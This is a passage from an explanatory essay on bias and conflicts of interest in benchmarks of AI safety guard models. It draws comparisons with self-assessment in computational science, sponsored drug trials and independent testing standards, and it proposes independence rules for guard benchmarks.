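White Circle had three language models label whether each response was harmful and whether it was a refusal, then removed the responses on which the models disagreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but it probably also removes many borderline cases, where guards differ most.

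The scoring formula rewards speed as well as accuracy. White Circle multiplies a guard's F1 scores together, then adjusts the result for errors during the run and for running time. A guard with perfect accuracy that exceeds the time limit can score at most 0.7. If the formula used two F1 scores, a guard at top speed with 0.84 on both would score about 0.71 (0.84 × 0.84) and rank above the slower, perfectly accurate one.

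Speed matters to buyers, and White Circle is open about its penalty for slow guards. But a company that sells fast guards benefits from a large penalty, and a combined score doesn't show how much of a lead comes from speed. Artificial Analysis reports latency separately from F1, so buyers can decide how much accuracy to give up for a faster guard.

Fiddler (2025) is another seller that tested its own products. It compared its Trust Models with services from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI on accuracy, latency and cost, then recommended the Trust Models to buyers who care about latency, cost and security. Fiddler may be right about its products, but it chose both the tests and the priorities that led to the recommendation.

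Other guard makers can enter CircleGuardBench by running it themselves and sending the results to White Circle, which validates them. This makes the benchmark easy to enter and repeat, but it also gives the test items to every entrant, who could train a later guard on them.

Keeping the items private would prevent this, at least until someone leaked them or a company kept a copy of those it received during testing. New private items can also reveal weaknesses that published tests miss, as Young's new prompts did for Qwen3Guard.

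However, keeping test items private doesn't remove the advantage of a shared policy or data pipeline. It also prevents rivals from inspecting the labels or working out whether their models lost because they missed harm or because they define it differently. Others found the problems with the Aegis labels and ShieldGemma's guideline only because the testers had published enough detail to check.

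## Do researchers in other fields rate their own methods too highly?

Like guard makers, researchers who develop statistical and biological methods test their own work, and they usually publish a new method with a comparison that favours it. In a few later studies of such results, new methods generally did worse when other people ran the comparison, although on average they still did somewhat better than older ones.

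### The self-assessment trap

Journals and referees often require researchers to compare a new method with existing ones, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner", as Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) put it in *The self-assessment trap*. They surveyed 57 papers in which researchers had assessed their own methods, and none reported a method that was good but not the best.

Most of the papers reporting the best performance used only one or two measures. When researchers used more than two, most of their methods failed to come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers report the measures that suit their method. They may be right, but chance alone would produce a similar pattern. A method as good as its only rival would win on a single measure half the time, but on three independent measures at once only one time in eight. The absence of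 second-best methods is harder to explain this way. It suggests that researchers leave out unfavourable results, or that second-best methods rarely get published.

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a Simply Statistics blog post, describes a genomics meeting where every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, since the speakers had a reason to favour their own methods but no obvious reason to favour Bowtie over the other rivals. Similarly, the Qwen team had no obvious reason to favour any of the seven rival guards in its table over the others.

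### The same methods in neutral comparisons

New methods should beat older ones fairly often, so a survey of which methods win cannot separate bias from progress. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, dealt with this by following the same pairs of methods across papers. They recorded whether the new method beat the older one in the paper that introduced it, then checked whether it also did so in later papers by people who had developed neither. If the new method really was better, it should have kept winning.

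Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) introduced the idea of a neutral comparison in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) give three requirements for a neutral study: its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the data, methods and measures rationally. Reasonably neutral authors have no favourite and, at least as a group, have about equal experience with every method. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier acknowledge that few studies achieve this. One study that did so compared two curve-fitting techniques, and its authors included experts on both.

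Buchka and colleagues used a looser standard, under which a paper introducing a third method also counted as neutral between the two older ones. Their 27 studies covered ways of cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 sites. The table shows how often the newer method won, with ties counting as half a win.

| What they counted | Papers introducing the newer method | Neutral comparisons |
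|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs of methods) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A method no better than its rival would win about half the time. The new methods exceeded that rate by 45 percentage points in the papers that introduced them and by 14 points in neutral papers, so roughly a third of their apparent advantage remained. Counting separate tests gives about the same fraction.

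Buchka and colleagues describe the study as illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person extracting the results knew which papers were neutral and expected to find a bias. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals. Because they counted only wins, they would miss some exaggeration. For example, a method that led by ten points in its own paper and by one point elsewhere would count as a winner both times.

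### What happens when two papers exchange tests?

Buchka's results do not show why the new methods won less often. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for the cause by taking two papers on the same problem and running each paper's method on the other paper's test. They did this once for sorting cancer patients into subtypes from molecular data and once for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions.

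| Method | Problem | On its own paper's test | On the other paper's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Clearly first | Fourth of eight at best |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | First or joint first on most measures | Still first |
| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings, first in 5 |
| MBCdeg2 | Gene activity | Good, apart from some settings where it fails | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

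Nießl and colleagues then changed the data, the rival methods or the measures, one at a time. Changing the data had the largest effect for both problems. On measures of survival, PINSPlus came first in all the other combinations that used its own paper's data, but was among the worst on NEMO's data. Changing the rivals had little effect on the ranks of the two gene-activity methods.

All ten cancer types in NEMO's test are also among the 34 in PINSPlus's, so a reader who saw only the names of the data sets would have expected the two tests to agree. On its own paper's versions of those ten data sets, PINSPlus found patient groups with significantly different survival in nine. The two teams had prepared the data differently, for example by filtering out different patients and measurements, and Nießl and colleagues think this explains most of the difference in results.

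The experiment also helps to separate the effect of the choice of data from the effect of the researchers' skill with their own method. Nießl's team had developed none of the four methods, ran all of them, and fixed the settings before seeing any results, so PINSPlus's fall was not caused by a switch to a less experienced team. The separation is incomplete, though, because the team mostly kept the original papers' settings, and a method's developers might have known how to adjust it for unfamiliar data.

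Four methods are too few to give a rate. They also come from unusually open researchers, since most of the papers that Nießl and colleagues considered had no public code that could reproduce their results. The team does not accuse any of these researchers of rigging a test. The SFMEB paper contained a programming error that raised some rival methods' scores, and correcting it made SFMEB's lead clearer. NEMO, the method that held up, was also the one whose developers had reused the test from their own earlier comparison study, so they had less freedom to fit the test to the method.

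### More effort for one's own method

Researchers tend to put more work into their own method than into its rivals. Buchka and colleagues point out that researchers look for a bug when their own method gets a strangely bad result, but may accept the same result from a rival method without checking. They may also tune their own method carefully and leave the others at default settings.

Even without favouritism, the settings used for a competing method vary from paper to paper. The PINSPlus and NEMO papers both included a method called SNF, but one allowed it at most 5 patient groups and the other 15, and they differed on three other settings. Nießl and colleagues found that these differences changed SNF's performance considerably, though neither version was consistently better. A similar difference may explain why two Alibaba teams got such different XSTest scores for PolyGuard.

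Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, describes a subtler problem. (Sauer and Nießl are the same researcher, so the two works are not independent.) Researchers developing a method informally try it on some data, improve it and try again. If they later use the same data in the published comparison, they have already fitted the method to the test, even if unintentionally. Guard makers are especially exposed to this problem because they usually have their own benchmark available during development.

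Unpublished failures are the hardest part to measure because nobody outside the team sees them. Researchers can drop a data set, a measure or a whole version of their method before writing the paper. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as the missing second-best methods in Norel's survey. An exception is a later preprint, quoted by Sauer, in which the developers of MBCdeg wrote that they had claimed high performance because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The published version of the preprint omits that sentence.

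Bias is still hard to prove in a particular paper. Sauer argues that a proper check would need several neutral teams to repeat the study, each as skilled in every method as the original team. Such teams are hard to find, because researchers who know a method well tend to like it.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence on the related question of whether trials favour the company that pays for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

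Sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

Ordinary measures of study quality do not explain the difference. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, whether they followed patients up properly, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

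Even a well-run trial can be designed to answer a question that suits its sponsor. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials cannot show whether the drug is better than a competitor's. The choice of rival guard models similarly affected the estimates of WildGuard's home advantage.

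The sponsored and independent trials in Cochrane's evidence did not generally test the same pairs of treatments, a weakness that Buchka's study avoids. Companies may sponsor more trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. The effect is also less clear in some specialties. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies from surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Those six include the only two that had searched for trials systematically.

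### What carries over to guard models?

The same incentives apply when one team builds both the benchmark and the guard model, and quality checks can miss the resulting bias here too. BabelSafe passed a search for duplicate items and still favoured BabelGuard, much as a properly blinded trial can still favour its sponsor.

Published guard comparisons also contain a few pairs like those Buchka and colleagues followed. Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over PolyGuard on prompts disappeared in the YuFeng-XGuard team's results, although that team also works at Alibaba and had no obvious reason to favour PolyGuard. WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 2 held up better. In scores from Kang and colleagues, who built neither guard, WildGuard is ahead in five of the six areas shown earlier. Nobody seems to have counted such pairs systematically, so Buchka's 64% has no equivalent for guards.

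The biggest difference is what makes an answer correct. SFMEB and MBCdeg2 ran on simulated data, where the researchers decide in advance which genes differ, so two teams can argue about whether the simulation is realistic but not about which genes differ in it. A safety label depends on a policy, so two teams can disagree about the right label without either being wrong.

The contrast is less sharp for real biological data. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* points out that the truth is often unknown there. Nobody knows the correct subtypes for the patients in the PINSPlus and NEMO tests. Both teams checked whether their groups differed in survival, and NEMO's team also looked at clinical details such as age and the spread of the tumour. That is closer to the position of a guard maker, who also has to decide what counts as a good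 answer. But survival is still a fact about the patients, unlike a policy, which someone has to choose.

This makes a neutral comparison of guards harder to define. People with no favourite guard must still label the test under some policy, and that policy will be closer to some guards' training than to others'. They also need to know every guard equally well, or they may leave gaps like the one in Artificial Analysis's guideline for ShieldGemma. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, a study of what predicts accurate biology software, counts a comparison as neutral only if the test data are independent of the tools' training data. Hu's Safety-Flag would not meet that condition for WildGuard or Aegis.

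Guards allow a more precise version of the exchange experiment. Pham and colleagues came close to the original version with PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, but exchanging whole benchmarks changes the texts and the labelling rules together. Two teams could instead label both sets of texts under both policies, giving four tests. If a guard led whenever the labels followed its own team's policy, regardless of who wrote the texts, the rules would explain its home advantage. If it led on its own team's texts under either policy, familiarity with the data would be the more likely cause.

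## Which independence rules could safety benchmarks adopt?

Safety benchmarks could borrow many of the written independence rules that already apply to laboratories testing helmets, drinking water or electrical goods. These rules would need some additions, because they mostly deal with money and staff, and a guard model can also gain from sharing a policy or data with the benchmark.

### What testing laboratories have to do

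A manufacturer's in-house laboratory can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, because the standard does not require independence from the product's maker. The laboratory must act impartially and not let commercial or financial pressure affect its work. It must also keep looking for risks to its impartiality, such as those from ownership, contracts, staff relationships and marketing, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one.

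Under this duty, a guard maker that also wrote a benchmark would have to reduce the risk, for instance by leaving that benchmark out of any average used to rank guards. Disclosing its authorship in a footnote would not be enough.

The standard also expects laboratories to compare their results with other laboratories' results where they can. Guard testers could benefit from doing the same, since two teams' F1 scores for DynaGuard-4B on the same benchmark differed by nearly 18 points.

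A related standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers bodies that inspect products and installations. Its 2012 edition defines three degrees of independence.

| Type | Whom it inspects for | Its connection to the items inspected |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | Neither the body nor its staff design, make, sell, own or use them |
| B | Only its parent organisation | A separate unit of that organisation, which does not design or make them |
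| C | Its parent and others | The organisation may design or make them, but different people must do the inspecting |

The standard's types fit benchmark papers fairly well, although it was not written for them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which built GuardBench and has no guard of its own in the benchmark, is close to type A. A guard maker that publishes a test for everyone to use is closest to type C. Most of these teams would have to change how they work to meet even type C, because a single project usually produces both the guard and the test. AI2 could have met the type C condition by giving WildGuardTest to colleagues who had no part in training WildGuard.

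### Face recognition: vendors never see the test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a long-standing public test of face recognition software. Developers send NIST compiled software that follows a published interface. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. Developers first run their software on a small validation set, so that NIST can confirm it behaves the same way on NIST's computers as on theirs.

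This arrangement stops developers from training on the test items. It also removes most arguments about set-up, because each developer prepares its own entry. And it limits the choice of threshold. In many comparisons, NIST sets the thresholds so that every product wrongly matches the same small share of pairs of different people, such as one in a million, and then compares how often the products fail to match two pictures of the same person.

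Hidden test items can expose an advantage that comes from training data, but they can't correct it. In a 2019 report on demographic differences in face recognition, NIST tested products on secret photographs and found that many wrongly matched Asian faces far more often than white faces, but that some products developed in Asia did not. NIST suggested that the training data might be the reason.

NIST also has an easier job than a guard tester in one respect, because whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on anyone's policy.

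### Antivirus software: vendors can answer back

Antivirus testing is a closer match, because vendors and testers can disagree about whether borderline programs, such as those that bundle unwanted advertising, are malicious. Vendors and testers formed the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, and it adopted a testing standard in 2018.

A tester who follows the standard notifies vendors before a test and gives them a plan covering the method, funding and any conflicts of interest. Vendors can comment on the plan and later on the results. AMTSO then publishes its view of whether the tester followed the standard, but does not judge which product is best.

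Notice and comment mainly prevent mistakes a tester would not spot alone, such as running a product with an important feature switched off. Disclosure lets readers see who paid. Neither prevents a vendor from tuning its product to the kind of test the plan describes.

Giving vendors a say also gives them some power over testers. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and three security companies in 2018, alleging that they had conspired to avoid testers who did not follow the standard. NSS dropped the case the next year, so no court ruled on the allegation.

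### AI's own rules

Abdu and Jacobs write in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies are also "key players in designing and marketing AI evaluations". The most developed attempt to set rules for outside evaluators is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to December 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, founded and chaired by Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

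The Forum followed AEF-1 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It concerns evaluators who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. The table lists the main conditions in both documents.

| Subject | Condition | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The developer of the tested system had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | AEF-1, 2.2 |
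| Conflict policy | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it | AEF-1, 2.3 |
| Disclosure | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | AEF-1, 2.4 |
| Employment | A checklist asks whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors | AEF-1, 2.4 |
| Payment | No payment or reward depends on the findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with frontier AI companies | Letter |
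| Access | The evaluator sees what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and others | Letter |
| Publication | The evaluator keeps editorial control, and the company may redact only for listed reasons and within a time limit | Letter |
| Retaliation | The evaluator is protected from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering findings | Letter |

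Evaluators already work under conditions of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had kept the right to disclose it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

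An earlier arrangement gave the developer more influence over the text. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay and drafted a summary. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days of access to run a small number of tests itself.

### What critics say is missing

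The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed public case against these rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traced the money and staff connecting the Forum's members to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), looked for gaps in that document.

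The first gap is that AEF-1's checklist covers only jobs that evaluators hold during the evaluation, so it misses a job that ended the month before or an offer for the month after. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In Bak-Coleman's clearest example, an evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still "No".

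That answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section. Because METR disclosed more than the question required, the example is weak evidence that it hid anything, though it is good evidence that the question is too narrow.

The second gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a rival developer from controlling the evaluator, although it does bar the developer of the tested system from doing so. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. In a later letter, the Forum narrows this gap by saying that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but a minority stake would probably still be allowed.

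Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that evaluators may go easy on a company so that it invites them back. In an invented example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then evaluates the company while considering a job offer from it. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should cover at least the job offer, but only if the evaluator recognises the conflict without being asked.

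Evaluators could publish how much of their revenue comes from AI developers' employees, as Transluce chose to do. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. A rule covering only payments from developers would therefore have missed 38% of its revenue.

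The Forum does not appear to have answered the second post point by point. METR had already responded to similar criticism in September, when Axios reported on the ties between evaluators and AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials also told Axios that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these labs are well suited to evaluating models.

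The reply about timing is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if it also covered when the discussions about the board seat began. Bak-Coleman sees the same weakness in the question about current jobs. Soon afterwards, an NPR report by Huo (2026), *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, described broader open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

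Bak-Coleman makes an argument about structure and public trust, without identifying an evaluation that came out too favourable. Sponsored drug trials still give some reason to worry, because they report favourable results more often even when they are well run. Under METR's own test, which is a sensible standard here, a conflict exists if an outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after full disclosure.

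OpenAI has published terms for outside safety assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that the terms set out four areas for review and seven principles. One area is the company's safeguards, including whether they withstand jailbreaks, so assessors could test guard models too. OpenAI wants assessors to reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix any problems found before publication and could ask for redactions.

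Giving a developer time to fix a problem makes sense when a report describes a working attack, but it causes trouble for a benchmark because the developer can use that time to train on whatever the findings reveal.

### Who writes the policy for a guard benchmark?

An evaluator could satisfy every ownership and employment rule in AEF-1 and still produce a comparison that favours one guard. Artificial Analysis makes no guard, but it scored AI2's WildGuard partly on WildGuardTest, which AI2 also made. The rules for guard benchmarks therefore need to cover where the policy, texts and labels came from, as well as who employs the testers.

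A guard model can still have a home advantage when a neutral body sets the benchmark's policy. For example, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on MLCommons's categories, so a benchmark that used those categories would test the model on nearly the same policy it was trained on.

The fairest solution is to label the same texts under several makers' policies and publish a score for each combination of guard and policy, but this takes a lot of work. NVIDIA's annotators for Aegis 2.0 each produced about 1,200 labels per month. At that pace, labelling 2,000 items three times each would take about five person-months under one policy and about twenty under four.

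An easier option is to write one policy, publish it well before the test and give every guard maker the same few hundred labelled examples. The examples matter because other specialised guards still trailed Iris after Reflection gave them its written policy. This option favours guards that accept a written policy over those with fixed categories, so the results should list the two kinds separately.

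### Who labels the items?

AEF-1's question about employment applies easily to human annotators. None of them should work for a company whose guard is being tested, and they shouldn't see any guard's verdict before they choose a label.

A rule about past jobs is harder to add. A 48-month period ending in December 2026 would begin a year before Meta published the first Llama Guard. So a rule that barred people, rather than just requiring disclosure, would exclude everyone who had worked on any of the guards in this comparison, including those who know most about how they fail. *PNAS* uses its 48-month period for disclosure, and guard benchmarks could sensibly do the same.

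A similar question should cover the language models that label items, because a guard may have an advantage when the same model labelled both its training data and the test, even if no person involved has a conflict. A benchmark should list every model that wrote or labelled its items and flag the guards that learned from the same series of models. The question should cover past work, because asking only about current ties would miss the problem.

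### Who holds the test?

Most guard models are easier to test in secret than face recognition software is, because their makers publish the weights. A tester can download a guard and run it on private items without asking anyone or revealing anything. The tester also doesn't need to stay on good terms with the maker, which removes most of Bak-Coleman's worry about future access. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, while anyone who has downloaded Llama Guard can test it indefinitely.

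If a guard runs only on a company's servers, the tester has to send the test items to the company, which could store them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester would find it hard to check whether the company complied. It is safer to treat those items as exposed after the first run and write new ones for the next round.

When test items are private, guard makers can't check the labels. A tester could release a random sample to everyone after the test and then retire those items. If reviewers disputed 30 labels in a sample of 200, or 15%, the share of disputed labels in the whole test would probably be between 10% and 20%. That estimate is precise enough to tell whether disputed labels could explain a lead of a few points.

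### Who chooses the settings for rival guards?

A guard's makers should choose its prompt template before the test. NIST achieves this by having developers submit their own software. A guard tester could get most of the benefit with AMTSO's method of sending each maker the planned settings and allowing a few weeks for corrections. If a maker does not reply, the tester would use the maker's published template. Under this rule, Google could have pointed out that Artificial Analysis's guideline for ShieldGemma left out sexual content.

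Testers should set every guard's threshold by the same rule. As in NIST's tests, they could set each threshold to produce the same false positive rate, say 2%, on a shared set of harmless prompts. They would then mainly compare the share of harmful prompts each guard catches. Guards that return only a verdict can't be adjusted, so testers would have to report their false positive and false negative rates as they stand. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode, so its developer would have to choose one in advance or enter them as two separate guards.

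Benchmarks also need to limit how many guards each company can enter. NemoGuard's F1 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If a company entered four equally good guards whose scores varied independently by that much, the best of the four would be expected to score about 1.9 points above their true level. That is more than the gap between first and second place on several benchmarks in the Qwen team's table. NIST limits how often a developer can submit software, and a guard benchmark could allow each company one main entry per round.

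### Who may publish?

The tester should publish every result from a round, and no maker should be able to withdraw a guard after seeing its score. Otherwise the published ranking will contain mostly the guards that did well. Makers should be able to attach a comment, as AMTSO allows, so they can explain that their policy permits something the benchmark counts as unsafe.

Safety benchmarks need less redaction than METR's work at Anthropic, because a tester who downloads a public guard learns few trade secrets. The exception is when a tester discovers a new attack that gets past several guards, since publishing its exact text could help people misuse the products those guards protect. The tester can withhold the text for a fixed period and still publish the score.

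If a maker retrains its guard during that period, the tester should run the new version on fresh items and publish both scores. Replacing the old score with a new one from the same items would reward the maker for learning the test.

Some commercial licences, the best-known being Oracle's database licence, restrict the publication of benchmark results. A tester should check the terms for any paid guard before spending months labelling data, and should list any company that refuses permission to publish.

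Reports also need enough detail for others to repeat the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes this as a general aim and recommends maximum transparency by default. For guards, the most useful details are the exact prompts, thresholds and verdicts on each item. If the items are private, the tester can still publish the verdicts by item number. The funding section should state what each partner paid for or supplied. Artificial Analysis did not do this for its partnership with NVIDIA.

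### What could a small academic team manage?

Running the guards takes little time. Testing 14 guards on 5,000 items requires 70,000 classifications, or about 19 hours at one second each. Young and Hu each published a comparison as sole author. Labels, legal advice and repeated rounds cost much more than running the guards.

| Rule | Could a small team meet it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build none of the guards tested | Yes | Less knowledge of how each guard works |
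| Disclose funding, past jobs and data sources | Yes | A few days of checking |
| Publish the policy and scoring rules in advance | Yes | Less freedom to change the plan later |
| Let makers correct their guards' settings | Yes | A few weeks' delay |
| Set thresholds by one rule | Yes, if the guard gives a score | A separate set of harmless prompts |
| Keep the items private | Yes, for guards with public weights | Outsiders can check fewer labels |
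| Label the items under several policies | Only for a small test | Months of annotators' time |
| Write new items every year | Probably not without a steady grant | Annotators and staff |
| Gain ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Unlikely | Audits, paperwork and permanent staff |

Several of the affordable rules would have changed results that guard makers have already published. For example, a single rule for thresholds and modes costs nothing to adopt and would have moved Qwen3Guard-8B out of first place on English prompts.

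Full independence sacrifices some expertise, because the people who best understand a guard model are usually the ones who built it. Outsiders can misconfigure it without noticing. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) list conflicts of interest and the need for specialised skills among the main difficulties in deciding who should create a test. They also note that developing an evaluation and running it are not always clearly distinct.

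Competing makers could each contribute the same number of items to a guard benchmark, while an outside team checks the labels, chooses the scoring rules and runs the test. This follows the idea from Boulesteix and colleagues that a group can be neutral even if its members are not. Equal contributions would not cancel every advantage. If AI2 and NVIDIA each supplied half the items, the rough estimates of home advantage from the Qwen team's table would shrink to about 5.5 points for WildGuard and 3.5 for NemoGuard, leaving WildGuard 2 points ahead for reasons unrelated to quality. A guard whose makers contributed nothing would be at a disadvantage against both.

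A permanent organisation could spread the remaining costs. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators, so that companies no longer choose who assesses them. For guard models, this body could hold the private test items, pay annotators and commission a new test each year. It would also have to decide whose policy to test first, and companies would have a reason to lobby for their own.
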